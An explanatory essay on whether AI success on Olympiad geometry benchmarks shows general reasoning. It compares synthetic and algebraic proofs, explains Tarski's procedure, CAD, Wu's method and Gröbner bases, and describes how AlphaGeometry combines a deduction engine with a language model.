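# Does solving a problem by a mechanical method show general reasoning?

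## The question, and the geometry behind it

Many theorems of plane geometry that people need ingenuity to prove can also be proved by routine algebra, and computer programs have proved them that way since the late 1970s. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) still use geometry theorems as a benchmark for reasoning. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare systems. When a system does well on one, people tend to draw conclusions about what it could do elsewhere. Whether those conclusions hold depends on how the system could have reached its answers, and in geometry the methods that don't need ingenuity are unusually well understood.

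### One problem, two solutions

The problem below is Problem 4 of the 2013 International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, and it opened the second day. According to Art of Problem Solving's *2013 IMO* (2019), Warut Suksompong and Potcharapol Suteparuk of Thailand proposed it.

Triangle ABC has all three angles smaller than 90°. Its altitudes, the lines from each corner at right angles to the opposite side, meet at a point H. The altitude from B meets side AC at M, and the altitude from C meets side AB at N. W is any point on side BC other than B and C. WX is a diameter of the circle through B, W and N, and WY is a diameter of the circle through C, W and M. The problem is to prove that X, Y and H lie on one line.

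The first step is not obvious. A short proof by Alexander Bogomolny, in *Problem 4 from the IMO 2013 - Synthetic Solution*, starts by adding F, the second point where the two circles cross, which is not in the problem statement. Mathematicians call such an addition an auxiliary construction. The rest of the proof is fairly quick once F is added.

- An angle that stands on a diameter of a circle is a right angle (Thales' theorem). So FX and FY are both at right angles to FW, which puts F on the line XY.
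- Miquel's theorem concerns a triangle with one point chosen on each side. The three circles that each pass through a corner and the two chosen points next to it share a point. Here that point is F, so F also lies on the circle through A, M and N.
- H lies on this third circle too, and AH is its diameter, because the angles at M and N are right angles. So FH is at right angles to FA.
- A, F and W lie on one line. Bogomolny passes over this quickly, but the reason is short. If a line through a point outside a circle cuts the circle twice, the distances from the point to the two cuts have the same product whichever line one draws. B, C, M and N all lie on the circle with diameter BC, so AN·AB = AM·AC. Those are also the products for A and the two original circles, and the points whose products for two crossing circles agree are exactly the points on the line through the crossings, W and F.

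XY and FH are therefore both perpendicular to AW at F, so they are the same line, and H lies on XY.

The other solution has no use for F. Leonard Giugiuc's proof, in Cut the Knot's *Problem 4 from the IMO 2013*, puts the triangle on a grid with A at (0, 2), B at (−2b, 0), C at (2c, 0) and W at (2a, 0), where a, b and c are unknown numbers. Everything else is calculation. The altitudes from A and C meet at H = (0, 2bc). Two linear equations give N, with some ugly fractions over 1 + b². X must lie straight above or below B, since the angle WBX stands on a diameter. Its height comes from one more equation, which says that the centre of the circle is as far from N as from W. The fractions then cancel:

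X = (−2b, 2b(c − a)) and Y = (2c, 2c(a + b)).

The slope of the line from H to X is (2b(c − a) − 2bc) / (−2b) = a. The slope of the line from H to Y is (2c(a + b) − 2bc) / 2c = a. Both lines pass through H with the same slope, so they are the same line, which proves that H, X and Y are collinear.

Someone could carry out this calculation correctly and learn very little about the figure. The line AW has slope −1/a, which means that XY is at right angles to AW. Bogomolny's whole proof depends on this fact. The algebra contains it too, but someone can finish the calculation without noticing it. However, the algebra never assumes that the angles are acute or that W lies between B and C, so Giugiuc gets a more general theorem, which excludes only right angles at B or C and the cases where W coincides with one of those corners.

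Bogomolny's proof uses the synthetic method, which deduces facts about points, lines, angles and circles from geometric rules. Giugiuc's uses the algebraic method, which turns the theorem into polynomial equations and calculates. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) sorts computer provers into the same two families. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) makes roughly the same division, calling the rule-based family more human-like and describing algebraic proofs as "of limited interest to human readers".

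A mechanical method is a fixed procedure that solves a class of problems by routine steps, without new ideas for each problem. An algebraic solution isn't necessarily mechanical. Giugiuc's falls a little short because a person chose where to put the axes and inserted the 2s that keep the fractions down. Wu's method, an algebraic procedure that the mathematician Wu Wen-tsun published in 1978, makes the calculation itself routine. A synthetic method can also be entirely mechanical. Understanding AI's *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry* describes the crudest version, which lists every fact that follows from the givens, then every fact that follows from those, and so on until it reaches the conclusion. This works on easy problems, but on hard ones the list grows out of control, especially when the program can also add its own points.

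### The Olympiad, and why its geometry is hard for people

The first International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) took place in Romania in 1959 with seven countries. More than 110 now take part, each with a team of up to six students under 20 who have not started higher education. The IMO's *What is IMO?* describes an exam of six problems, three a day over two days, with four and a half hours each day. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), geometry and number theory. Each is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. Only a few of the more than 600 contestants get full marks in any year, and sometimes one or none do. Contestants may not use calculators and must write out full proofs, but an incomplete proof can earn part of the marks.

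Typically two of the six problems are geometry, according to *AlphaGeometry* (Trinh and Luong, 2024), in which the AI laboratory Google DeepMind announced a geometry program. The organisers plan the problems to run from easiest to hardest in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so they meant the problem about X, Y and H to be one of the two easiest of its year.

A harder example is Problem 2 of 2026, in which two points K and L inside a triangle ABC satisfy three angle conditions. Contestants must prove that the centre of the circle through A, K and L is equally far from the midpoints of AB and AC. The solution in Evan Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026) adds eight points to the figure. The first two turn all three angle conditions into statements about four points on a circle. Four more come from extending lines until they meet those circles again. The last two are midpoints of new segments,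 and Chen, a mathematics coach and former gold medallist, calls adding them "the heart of the proof". After the first two points, the argument relies on a single theorem, the one about equal products that put A on the line WF above. The hard part is thinking of the eight points, since any serious contestant knows that theorem.

The British team finished equal eighth of 117 countries, and its marks give some idea of how hard the geometry problem, Problem 2, was. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists the six members' scores on it as 7, 0, 1, 3, 1 and 7. All six had full marks on Problems 1 and 4, and five had full marks on Problem 5, which comes after Problem 2 in the planned order. Six students are a small sample, and they did even worse on Problems 3 and 6, but they were very well prepared and most of them still made little progress on the geometry problem.

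Trinh and Luong note that one could add infinitely many points to a figure, and almost all of them are useless. Scientific American's *AI Does Math as Well as Math Olympians* similarly attributes the appeal of Olympiad problems to solutions that are usually short and elegant but take a lot of creativity to find.

Contestants do sometimes solve these problems by calculation, and a complete and correct argument earns full marks whatever its style. But they have about an hour and a half per problem and work by hand. When a figure is harder to calculate with than the one from 2013, the polynomials can fill pages, with a chance of a slip on every line. So these problems are hard for people partly because people are slow and unreliable at algebra. Computers are fast and reliable at it, which matters a good deal for what a computer's success can mean.

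### Geometry as an early test for machines

Computers began to prove geometry theorems in 1959, the year of the first Olympiad. Herbert Gelernter presented a "geometry theorem proving machine" at a Unesco conference in Paris that June, and the paper appeared in the proceedings the next year, according to the Cambridge University Press notice *H. Gelernter. Theorem proving by machine* (2014).

*FormalGeo* (2023), a later paper on writing geometry problems in machine-readable form, explains that the program searched backwards. For example, a standard school theorem is that if the sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, the angles at B and C are equal too. Let D be the midpoint of BC. A backward search starts from the conclusion and looks for a rule that would prove it. One such rule is that matching angles of congruent triangles are equal, so the new goal is to show that the triangles ABD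 and ACD are congruent. By another rule, they are congruent if their three pairs of matching sides are equal. AB and AC are equal by assumption, BD and CD are equal because D is the midpoint, and AD belongs to both triangles. Every goal now follows from what was given, and the same steps read forwards are a proof.

Gelernter also gave the program a diagram, and the program dropped any intermediate goal that was false in the diagram. Without such a filter, a backward search soon produces too many unprovable goals to work through. People first had to translate each problem into the program's notation.

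Geometry is attractive for this purpose partly because schools had taught it for centuries as training in rigorous thought, so success would look like thinking. Yet its rules fit on a few pages, and a program needs no knowledge of the world to apply them. Each line of a proof is also either right or wrong, so nobody has to argue about whether the program succeeded. The mathematician Ngô Bảo Châu, a former Olympiad gold medallist, gave a related reason in a 2024 comment that Trinh and Luong print. He said that finding these proofs is a little like chess, with rather few sensible moves at every step. The possible moves may be infinite, but a program that learns to recognise the sensible ones can finish its search.

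Those same features are also a reason for caution. A purpose-built procedure does well when a problem has a small set of rules, needs no outside knowledge and allows every answer to be checked automatically, and few other problems meet those conditions.

### From a test score to a general ability

Suppose that a program solves a set of Olympiad geometry problems. The argument from there to a wider ability has three steps:

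1. The system solved the test.
2. Solving the test takes reasoning.
3. So the system can reason, and can do so on other tasks.

Published versions of the argument are usually more cautious than this. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, the AlphaGeometry paper, Trinh, Wu and He (2024) call Olympiad proofs a "notable milestone in human-level automated reasoning" because of the problems' reputed difficulty among the best young mathematicians. This is step 2 with its usual support. Trinh and Luong come closer to step 3 in their announcement, where they place such problems "on the path towards more advanced and general AI systems", though they also describe reasoning that generalises across mathematical fields as a long-term goal. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, on the successor program, treats a higher score on geometry problems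 as a leap forward in "challenging mathematical reasoning tasks" in general.

A mechanical method challenges step 2, which is a claim about every possible way of solving the test but rests on evidence from only one kind of solver, people. Very few people can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their heads, and those who can are remarkable. A few lines of code can do it too, but nobody concludes that the code would be good at law. If a fixed procedure can prove the theorem about X, Y and H with no idea specific to that theorem, then solving it does not require the kind of insight that finds F. A correct proof may come from a system that found F or from one that compared two slopes, and the score alone does not show which.

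The conclusion could still be true. A system might solve geometry problems by calculation and reason very well about other things, or it might really find the extra points. The objection removes one reason for believing step 3, but there may be others.

Defenders of the inference can reply that calculation is reasoning, since each line follows logically from the one before. That is a fair use of the word, but it saves step 2 at the expense of step 3, because skill with polynomials is no reason to expect skill at a task without them. A better reply is to examine the proofs as well as the score. Evan Chen examined some of AlphaGeometry's solutions for DeepMind and praised them partly because they use classical rules about angles and similar triangles, where one could have imagined "pages and pages of tedious algebra calculation". This replaces the claim that any solver must reason with a claim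 about how one solver worked, which is easier to defend but needs its own evidence. Defenders can also point out that if a mechanical method solves only the easier part of a test, it doesn't refute step 2 for the rest.

Step 3 has a separate weakness, which would remain even if nobody had found a mechanical method. Understanding AI doubts that programs like AlphaGeometry lead towards general intelligence, because they work only where a computer can check each proposed solution, and most problems people care about allow no such check. One can accept that a program reasons about geometry and still doubt that it could reason about anything else.

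The doubt about method is fairly easy to settle for a program built for one domain, such as Gelernter's, because someone can read the code and see what it does. It is harder to settle for general-purpose models. These are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more of it, and their developers train them for many tasks. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025), on its page *International AI safety report 2025*, gives writing, coding and translating as examples of what general-purpose AI does. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that such models reached gold-medal scores on the whole Olympiad in 2025 and a first perfect score in July 2026. On a geometry problem, such a model could look for an extra point or set up coordinates, and its developers did not specify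 in advance which it would do.

How much the objection weakens step 2 therefore depends on how much of geometry a fixed procedure can cover and how much computing time it needs. One example from 2013, with the axes chosen by hand, isn't enough to establish either.

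## How algebra decides theorems of geometry

By 1930 the logician Alfred Tarski had a fixed procedure that, in one sense, covers all of elementary geometry. It always gives the right answer, but it is far too slow to prove anything interesting. Practical methods came almost fifty years later, and they are faster because they cover only part of elementary geometry.

### Tarski's decision procedure

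A decision procedure is an algorithm that correctly determines, in finitely many steps, whether any statement in a given class is true or false. A class of statements is decidable if it has such a procedure. In *A Decision Method for Elementary Algebra and Geometry*, a reprint of a 1948 monograph, Tarski (1998) compares a decision procedure to a recipe that specifies what to do at each step, "so that no intelligence is required to follow it". The procedure may take longer than a human lifetime to finish, and it might not explain its answer.

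To prove that geometry is decidable, one must first define geometry. In *What is Elementary Geometry?*, Tarski allows variables that stand for points, the usual logical words ("and", "not", "for every", "there is") and two relations: y lies between x and z, and x is as far from y as z is from u. This is enough to describe lines, circles, triangles and polygons with a fixed number of corners, because a few points fix each of these figures. For example, "z is on the line through x and y" means that one of the three points lies between the other two. Most of a school geometry course can be stated in this language.

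Coordinates then turn each point into a pair of real numbers, and each relation into equations or inequalities between polynomials, which are expressions that combine numbers and letters by adding, subtracting and multiplying. The theorem becomes a statement about real numbers that contains "for every" and "there is". Tarski's procedure removes these phrases one at a time, a process called quantifier elimination. England (2024) gives a small example in *Recent Developments in Real Quantifier Elimination and Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition*: "x² + bx + 1 is positive for every x". Whether this is true depends on b, and elimination replaces it with −2 < b < 2, which does not contain x. If a statement has no free letter like b, elimination ends with comparisons between specific numbers, such as 0 < 1, which anyone can check.

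Elimination is possible because a polynomial can change sign only at a root, a value where it equals zero. The number of real roots of x² + bx + 1 determines whether it is ever zero or negative, and the coefficients determine that number. Feferman (2006) explains in *Tarski's influence on computer science* that Tarski generalised Sturm's rule for counting the roots of a polynomial in an interval.

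The German invasion of France in 1940 stopped a Paris edition of Tarski's work when it existed only as page proofs, and the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, finally published the work in 1948. The University of California Press page for a later edition, *A Decision Method for Elementary Algebra and Geometry*, mentions the hope of building a decision-making machine, but Tarski seems not to have cared much about machines. In 1957 George Collins gave a conference talk on programming parts of the procedure for an IBM computer, and he later told Feferman that Tarski "didn't show any appreciation" for the work.

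### Why the procedure is slow

According to Feferman, the running time of Tarski's procedure appears to eventually exceed 2^n, 2^(2^n), 2^(2^(2^n)), and every other tower of powers of 2 with a fixed height.

In the mid-1970s Collins published a much faster replacement, cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD). In England's example, with b on the horizontal axis and x on the vertical, CAD cuts the plane along the curve where x² + bx + 1 = 0, and along the vertical lines b = −2 and b = 2, where the curve turns back on itself. This gives 17 pieces: seven regions, eight stretches of curve or line, and two single points. Within each piece the polynomial is always positive, always negative or always zero, so testing one point gives its sign throughout the piece. The pieces also stack in columns above the b-axis, which makes it easy to read off the values of b for which some x gives zero or less,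 namely b ≤ −2 and b ≥ 2. For every other b the polynomial is always positive, which is the answer above.

So CAD replaces infinitely many cases with finitely many tests, but the number of steps grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables n, like 2^(2^n). That expression is 65,536 for four variables and about 3 followed by 38 zeros for seven. Real step counts depend on more than this formula, but even the parallelogram theorem below, a very small geometry problem, has seven variables.

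How much this matters in practice depends on the use. *Automating Equational Proofs in Dirac Notation* (2024) reports that many formulas about real numbers are still out of reach of the best verification tools. *Quantifier Elimination for Normal Cone Computations* (2024) notes that real applications don't usually show the worst-case complexity. England describes decades of improvements that have pushed the "doubly exponential wall" back without removing it. Feferman cites a theorem of Fischer and Rabin that any procedure for real algebra needs exponentially many steps on some statements, so no improvement can remove the difficulty entirely. The theorem applies to real algebra as a whole, though, and a smaller class of statements may be much easier.

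### Wu's method

Wu Wen-tsun, a topologist, found such a class. During the Cultural Revolution, he learned and worked alongside the labourers at a computer manufacturer. Wu (2008) recalls in *Selected Works of Wen-Tsun Wu* that the power of the machines struck him there, while he was also studying the history of Chinese mathematics. In his 1978 paper, he credits Chinese algebraists of the twelfth to fourteenth centuries with the main operations he used.

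Wu left out betweenness, so the hypotheses and conclusion of a theorem are all equations, with no inequalities. He wrote that the method could prove quite difficult theorems with pencil and paper, and he had not yet programmed it. Wu pointed out that methods published by Hermann in 1926 could already decide the same class of theorems in theory, but that the expressions grew so large that even the simplest theorems were hardly provable. He avoided this by using the fact that people usually state geometry problems by building up a figure one point at a time.

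The method starts by assigning coordinates to the points in the figure. Some coordinates can be chosen freely, and Wu writes these as u1, u2 and so on. The hypotheses determine the others, which he writes as x1, x2 and so on. *Geometric theorem proving* (Buchholtz, 2010) lists the equations that correspond to geometric facts. In these equations, A is the point (a1, a2), and likewise for B, C and D.

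| Geometric fact | Equation |
|---|---|
| A, B and C are on one line | (a1 − b1)(b2 − c2) = (a2 − b2)(b1 − c1) |
| AB is parallel to CD | (a1 − b1)(c2 − d2) = (a2 − b2)(c1 − d1) |
| AB is perpendicular to CD | (a1 − b1)(c1 − d1) + (a2 − b2)(c2 − d2) = 0 |
| AB is as long as CD | (a1 − b1)² + (a2 − b2)² = (c1 − d1)² + (c2 − d2)² |
| A is the midpoint of BC | 2a1 = b1 + c1 and 2a2 = b2 + c2 |

With all terms moved to one side, each hypothesis has the form f = 0 and the conclusion to be proved has the form g = 0, where f and g are polynomials.

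At this stage several equations may share the same unknowns. The next step puts them in triangular form, in which the first equation contains x1 and no other unknown, the second adds x2, the third adds x3, and so on. The method starts with the last unknown. If two equations contain it, the method divides one by the other and keeps the remainder, which has a lower degree in that unknown. It repeats the division until only one equation contains the unknown, then moves on to the unknown before it.

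The division is ordinary long division of polynomials with one change, which avoids fractions. Say that g and h are polynomials in y, and that the highest term of h is b·y^m, where b may contain other letters. One first multiplies g by b as often as necessary, and then divides. The outcome is

b^k · g = q·h + r,

where r has a lower degree in y than h. This is pseudo-division.

Now one takes the conclusion g and pseudo-divides it by the last equation of the triangle, then divides the remainder by the equation before that, and continues up to the first. Write f1, ..., fr for the triangular polynomials and s1, ..., sr for their leading coefficients, meaning the factors in front of the highest power of the newest unknown. All the divisions together give one identity:

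s1^k1 · s2^k2 ··· sr^kr · g = q1·f1 + q2·f2 + ... + qr·fr + R.

If the final remainder R is zero, the theorem follows. In any figure that satisfies the hypotheses, every f is zero, so the right-hand side is zero and the left-hand side must be too. Then either g is zero, which is the conclusion, or one of the leading coefficients s1, s2 and the rest is zero. The requirements that these coefficients are not zero are called the non-degeneracy conditions, and without them the theorem may fail or lose its meaning. The method generates these conditions, so nobody has to think of them in advance.

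A triangular equation may factorise. For example, (x − u)(x + u) = 0 describes two families of figures, and the theorem might hold for only one of them. Wu therefore splits the system into parts that cannot be split again and treats each part separately. He does this in his proof of Feuerbach's theorem, which says that the circle through the midpoints of a triangle's sides touches the inscribed circle and the three circles that each touch one side from outside. The equations split because all four of these circles satisfy them, and Wu confirms the contact for each by a calculation he calls "lengthy and tedious".

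After the splitting, a remainder other than zero means that the statement is false in general, at least if the coordinates may be complex numbers. So the method can refute as well as prove. Wu asked whether the two shorter sides and the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle satisfy x1^n + x2^n = x3^n, and the remainder was zero only for n = 2, which is Pythagoras' theorem. He also tested a false identity for the angles of a triangle:

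cos 2A + cos 2B + cos 2C + 4 cos A cos B cos C = 0.

The remainder was −1. That refutes the identity and also gives the correct one, since the left-hand side always equals −1.

### A parallelogram in full

The diagonals of a parallelogram bisect each other. To prove this by Wu's method, let the parallelogram be ABCD with A = (0, 0), B = (u1, 0) and C = (u2, u3). These three corners are free, apart from the choice of axes. The fourth corner D = (x2, x1) and the crossing point of the diagonals E = (x4, x3) are unknown. (Numbering the vertical coordinate first saves a little work.) There are four hypotheses:

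- AB is parallel to DC: h1 = u1x1 − u1u3 = 0.
- AD is parallel to BC: h2 = u3x2 − (u2 − u1)x1 = 0.
- E is on the diagonal AC: h3 = u3x4 − u2x3 = 0.
- E is on the diagonal BD: h4 = x1x4 − (x2 − u1)x3 − u1x1 = 0.

The polynomials h1 and h2 already have the right shape, but h3 and h4 both contain x4. Pseudo-dividing h4 by h3 removes it:

u3·h4 − x1·h3 = (u2x1 − u3x2 + u1u3)x3 − u1u3x1.

This still has x1 and x2 in the coefficient of x3. By h2, u3x2 can be replaced with (u2 − u1)x1, which reduces the coefficient to u1x1 + u1u3. By h1, u1x1 can be replaced with u1u3, in the coefficient and in the last term. The whole expression becomes 2u1u3x3 − u1u3². The triangular system is therefore

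f1 = u1x1 − u1u3
f2 = u3x2 − (u2 − u1)x1
f3 = 2u1u3x3 − u1u3²
f4 = u3x4 − u2x3.

Setting these to zero from the top down gives x1 = u3, then x2 = u2 − u1, x3 = u3/2 and x4 = u2/2. So D = (u2 − u1, u3) and E = (u2/2, u3/2), which is the midpoint of AC. It is also the midpoint of BD, since half of u1 + (u2 − u1) is u2/2.

That already proves the theorem, because every equation here has degree one in its new unknown and one can simply solve it. Wu's method doesn't need to solve anything, which matters when the equations contain squares. It takes the conclusion that AE is as long as EC, which simplifies to

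g = 2u2x4 + 2u3x3 − u2² − u3² = 0,

and divides. Pseudo-division by f4 gives

u3·g = 2u2·f4 + (u2² + u3²)(2x3 − u3).

The bracket 2x3 − u3 is f3 without its factor u1u3, so multiplying by u1u3 leaves no remainder:

u1u3²·g = 2u1u2u3·f4 + (u2² + u3²)·f3.

This line is the proof for the diagonal AC, and anyone can check it by multiplying out. The same procedure also gives zero for "BE is as long as ED".

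The leading coefficients are u1, u3, 2u1u3 and u3 again, so the conditions are u1 ≠ 0 and u3 ≠ 0. The first means A and B are different points, and the second means C is not on the line AB. Both are necessary. If u3 = 0, the four corners lie on one line, the diagonals overlap, and E could be anywhere on it.

With u1 = 4, u2 = 6 and u3 = 2, the known corners are A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (6, 2). Then h1 = 4x1 − 8 = 0 gives x1 = 2, and h2 = 2x2 − 2x1 = 0 gives x2 = 2, so D = (2, 2). The equations for the diagonals are 2x4 − 6x3 = 0 and 2x4 + 2x3 − 8 = 0, so x3 = 1 and x4 = 3. This puts E at (3, 1), which agrees with the formula. The squared lengths of AE and EC are both 10, and those of BE and ED are both 2.

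Calculating with numerical coordinates proves the theorem for one parallelogram. Replacing the numbers with letters proves it for every parallelogram, but so can checking enough well-chosen numerical examples, because a polynomial of known degree that is zero at enough well-chosen points is zero everywhere. Jiang and Zhang (2012), in *A Review and Prospect of Readable Machine Proofs for Geometry Theorems*, list "proving-by-examples" among the algebraic methods that followed Wu's.

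### What the side conditions are worth

Textbooks rarely state conditions like u3 ≠ 0. Wu thought this a serious weakness of traditional proofs, and one of his examples was also a parallelogram. The theorem that its opposite sides are equal can fail when all four corners lie on one line. If A, B, C and D are at 0, 4, 6 and 100 on the horizontal axis in the coordinates above, both equations for parallel sides hold, but AB has length 4 and CD has length 94. A proof in Euclid's style uses many earlier theorems, each with unstated exceptions of this kind, and Wu argued that checking them all is practically impossible even for a moderately difficult theorem.

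The conditions the algebra produces are sufficient for the theorem but not always necessary. Buchholtz works through Simson's theorem as an example. The theorem is that if perpendiculars are drawn from a point on the circle through A, B and C to the three sides of the triangle, the points where they meet the sides lie on one line. With A = (0, 0), B = (u1, 0) and C = (u2, u3), the method proves this under four conditions. One is u1u3 ≠ 0, which means that the triangle is not flat. Two more require the squared lengths of BC and AC to be nonzero. The last is u2 ≠ 0, which excludes a right angle at A, although Simson's theorem is true for right-angled triangles. This condition arose because two equations contained the last unknown, one with leading coefficient u2 and the other with u3, and Buchholtz kept the one with u2. Keeping the other would have required only u3 ≠ 0, which the first condition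 already guarantees.

So someone who wants the exact theorem still has to decide which conditions matter. This is usually easy, but it takes some geometry that the procedure doesn't do.

### Gröbner bases

Bruno Buchberger developed a different algebraic method for the same purpose. If we multiply the hypotheses by any polynomials and add the results, the sum is zero in every figure that satisfies the hypotheses. If the conclusion g is one of these sums, the theorem is true. We can try to check this by dividing g by the hypotheses in turn, but the remainder can depend on their order. Buchberger's algorithm adds further sums to the list of hypotheses until the order makes no difference. The enlarged list is a Gröbner basis, and g is one of the sums exactly when its remainder is zero. Another version of the method proves the theorem by contradiction. It adds the equation z·g = 1, where z is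 a new unknown, which can hold only if g is not zero. If the Gröbner basis then contains the number 1, the equations imply 1 = 0, so no figure satisfies the hypotheses and violates the conclusion.

With the Gröbner method, unlike Wu's, someone has to supply the non-degeneracy conditions. Collapsed parallelograms satisfy h1 to h4 but violate the conclusion, so a Gröbner prover correctly reports that the theorem doesn't follow. It succeeds once a person adds w·u1·u3 = 1, where w is another new unknown, because this equation forces u1 and u3 to be nonzero.

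### The record before 2024

Before Wu, the results were modest. According to Jiang and Zhang, Gelernter's program proved a little over 50 school-level theorems. CAD came into use only after Wu's paper. Feferman dates the first CAD program, by Collins's student Dennis Arnon, to 1979–80. Arnon also used CAD to prove several difficult geometry theorems.

Then Shang-Ching Chou wrote a prover based on Wu's method that proved 512 non-trivial theorems. Jiang and Zhang give this figure, as does Maplesoft's page on geometry proving in its algebra software. Dongming Wang built another prover on an extension of one of Wu's procedures, and reports in *On Wu's Method for Proving Constructive Geometric Theorems* that it proved more than a hundred non-trivial theorems and helped to discover some interesting new ones. These figures count only successes, so they don't give a success rate. Still, a few hundred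 theorems are hard to dismiss as a lucky selection, and Feuerbach's theorem is well beyond most school courses.

In 1989 Art Quaife gave a version of Tarski's axioms for geometry to Otter, a general logic prover that derives consequences from any list of axioms. One of the hardest theorems it proved was that the diagonals of a rectangle bisect each other. Jiang and Zhang report that this took 555.59 seconds and 23,764 intermediate statements. The rectangle theorem is a special case of the theorem above, which takes half a page by hand with Wu's method. Computers are much faster now, but most of this difference comes from the method.

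Olympiad problems are a harder test. In a 2004 master's thesis, Peter Novotný translated 17 of them, from the contests of 1984 to 2003, into Gröbner basis problems. Miroslav Olšák described the outcome in *geometry problems*, an online discussion that Commelin (2019) opened. The method proved none of the 17 until Novotný added non-degeneracy conditions by hand, after which it proved 11.

The jump from none to 11 shows how much can depend on a few lines that a person adds. The method proved six of the seven problems in the positions the Olympiad planned as easiest (Problems 1 and 4), five of the eight in the middle positions (2 and 5), and neither of the two in the hardest (3 and 6). Two hard problems are far too few to support a firm conclusion, and the order may have meant less in the 1980s, but the pattern is what one would expect if harder problems also tend to have larger equations. The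 twenty contests probably had more than 17 geometry problems, so these 17 may be the ones that were easiest to write as equations.

The 2004 results also reflect the software and computers of the time. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) used Wu's method on a laptop to solve 15 of the 30 problems in an Olympiad set.

### Where the algebra stops

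The most basic limit of Wu's method is that it handles only equations, not inequalities. It cannot use the fact that a point lies inside a triangle or between two others, or that an angle is acute. Often the proof doesn't need such facts, as with the 2013 problem about X, Y and H. But if a theorem is true for the internal bisector of an angle and false for the external one, the equations alone cannot distinguish the two cases, and the method will not prove it. It also cannot prove theorems that themselves state an inequality, such as that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. CAD can handle both kinds of theorem, but it requires much more computation.

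Inequalities cannot be included by rewriting them as equations. A real number a is at least zero exactly when a = t² for some real t. But the algebra applies equally to real and complex numbers, and every complex number is a square, so adding the equation a = t² excludes no values of a.

The same fact makes the method's negative answers less reliable than its positive ones. A zero remainder yields an identity that holds for real numbers as well as complex ones, so the proof is valid in ordinary geometry. A nonzero remainder shows only that the statement fails for complex coordinates. For example, the statement "if the distance from (0, 0) to (p, q) is zero, then p = 0" is true in the real plane. But over the complex numbers the point (1, i) satisfies p² + q² = 1 − 1 = 0, so the method rejects the statement. The real and complex answers agree for a large group of statements, which Buchholtz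 calls generic, and he cites Chou's estimate that this group includes perhaps 95% of the interesting ones. Wu's method is therefore a full decision procedure for equations over the complex numbers, but in real geometry it can reject some true statements.

Algebraic methods can also run out of memory, because the polynomials in the middle of a calculation can have hundreds or thousands of terms even if the problem and the answer are both short. Jiang and Zhang say that Miquel's five-circle theorem, about the circles around the five points of a star, is difficult for algebraic methods because it takes too much memory. The program GEX proves it easily by applying geometric rules. When Sinha and colleagues ran Wu's method, it either finished almost immediately or used up the laptop's 16 gigabytes of memory within five minutes, so extra time is not much use for the problems it failed to solve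 that way.

People also get little from reading the result. Jiang and Zhang complain that such large polynomials have no visible geometric meaning and are tedious to check by hand. The proofs can still be trusted, since a separate program can multiply out the final identity and confirm it, but they don't explain why the theorems are true. Chou, Gao and Zhang partly supplied an explanation in 1993 with the area method, which replaces coordinates with the areas of triangles and gives short, readable proofs of many well-known theorems, including Simson's and Feuerbach's.

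Finally, a person has to translate the problem. Maplesoft's page calls the approach "not automatic" because it often takes a good feeling for how to encode a problem efficiently. Even in the parallelogram example, putting A at the origin and B on the axis removed three variables. Sinha and colleagues translated their 30 problems by hand and could not express four of them because their software lacked the necessary constructions. Better software could fill that gap. The need for translation is a harder problem for anyone who wants to credit the machine with the whole solution, though it doesn't settle how much credit the translator deserves.

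### Is the method narrow?

Olšák raised a common objection in the discussion of Novotný's thesis. He believed algebraic methods were stronger at geometry than any synthetic approach, but he was less interested in them because they "cannot be generalized for other fields".

If "fields" means subjects, this is mostly wrong. As Sinha and colleagues point out, Wu's method applies to any problem whose hypotheses and conclusion are algebraic equations, including problems in solid and higher-dimensional geometry, where synthetic methods take great effort. Wu noted that changing the dictionary gives non-Euclidean, projective or finite geometries. An extension to equations with derivatives can derive Newton's law of gravitation from Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Gröbner bases are used even more widely. In *Gröbner Bases*, Buchberger lists coding theory, integer programming and partial differential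 equations among their uses, and his opening example is the motion of a robot. Quantifier elimination has uses in economics, mechanics and biology, according to *Quantifier Elimination for Normal Cone Computations*.

The rules about angles and circles in a program like GEX look much more like human reasoning than the mechanical calculation does, but they are useless for a robot arm. The mechanical calculation is more general in the range of subjects it covers.

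Olšák's objection is much stronger if it is about the form of the question. These methods need a fixed, finite list of unknowns and a precise statement in polynomials, and much of mathematics doesn't fit that form. Tarski found that even a small extension, adding variables for finite sets of points so that a statement can refer to polygons with any number of corners, makes the theory undecidable. The theory can then express the arithmetic of whole numbers, and no algorithm can settle every statement in it, however long it runs. An Olympiad problem in number theory or combinatorics typically asks about all whole numbers n, so a procedure that does very well on the geometry problems in the same exam may be unable even to start on the others.

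## What geometry programs solved, and which parts did the work

In January 2024 Trinh and colleagues reported that their program AlphaGeometry had solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, while Wu's method had solved ten. AlphaGeometry contains a trained language model, which seemed to account for the difference. Since then, one group has solved 15 of the problems with Wu's method, and another has solved 25 using random guesses in place of the language model.

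### How AlphaGeometry works

The program combines a deduction engine, which people wrote, with a language model, which Trinh and colleagues trained. The engine does all the proving, while the model only suggests points to add to the figure.

Half of the engine is a deductive database, an approach that Chou, Gao and Zhang published in 2000. It contains rules for deriving new facts from known ones. For example, if A, B, C and D lie on a circle, with C and D on the same side of AB, then the angles ACB and ADB are equal. The engine keeps applying its rules and adding the results to its list of facts until it finds nothing new.

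The other half does linear algebra on angles and lengths. Each line gets an unknown for its direction, so an angle is the difference of two unknowns, and "these two angles are equal" becomes a − b = c − d. Equal ratios take the same form after taking logarithms, since log(AB/CD) = log AB − log CD. The engine collects these equations and solves them by Gaussian elimination, the standard method of adding and subtracting equations to remove unknowns. For example, if four lengths satisfy a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, adding the two equations gives b = d, which the engine adds to its list of facts. This algebra is much weaker than Wu's method, because the equations can't contain squares or products of unknowns, but it is also much less likely to run out of memory.

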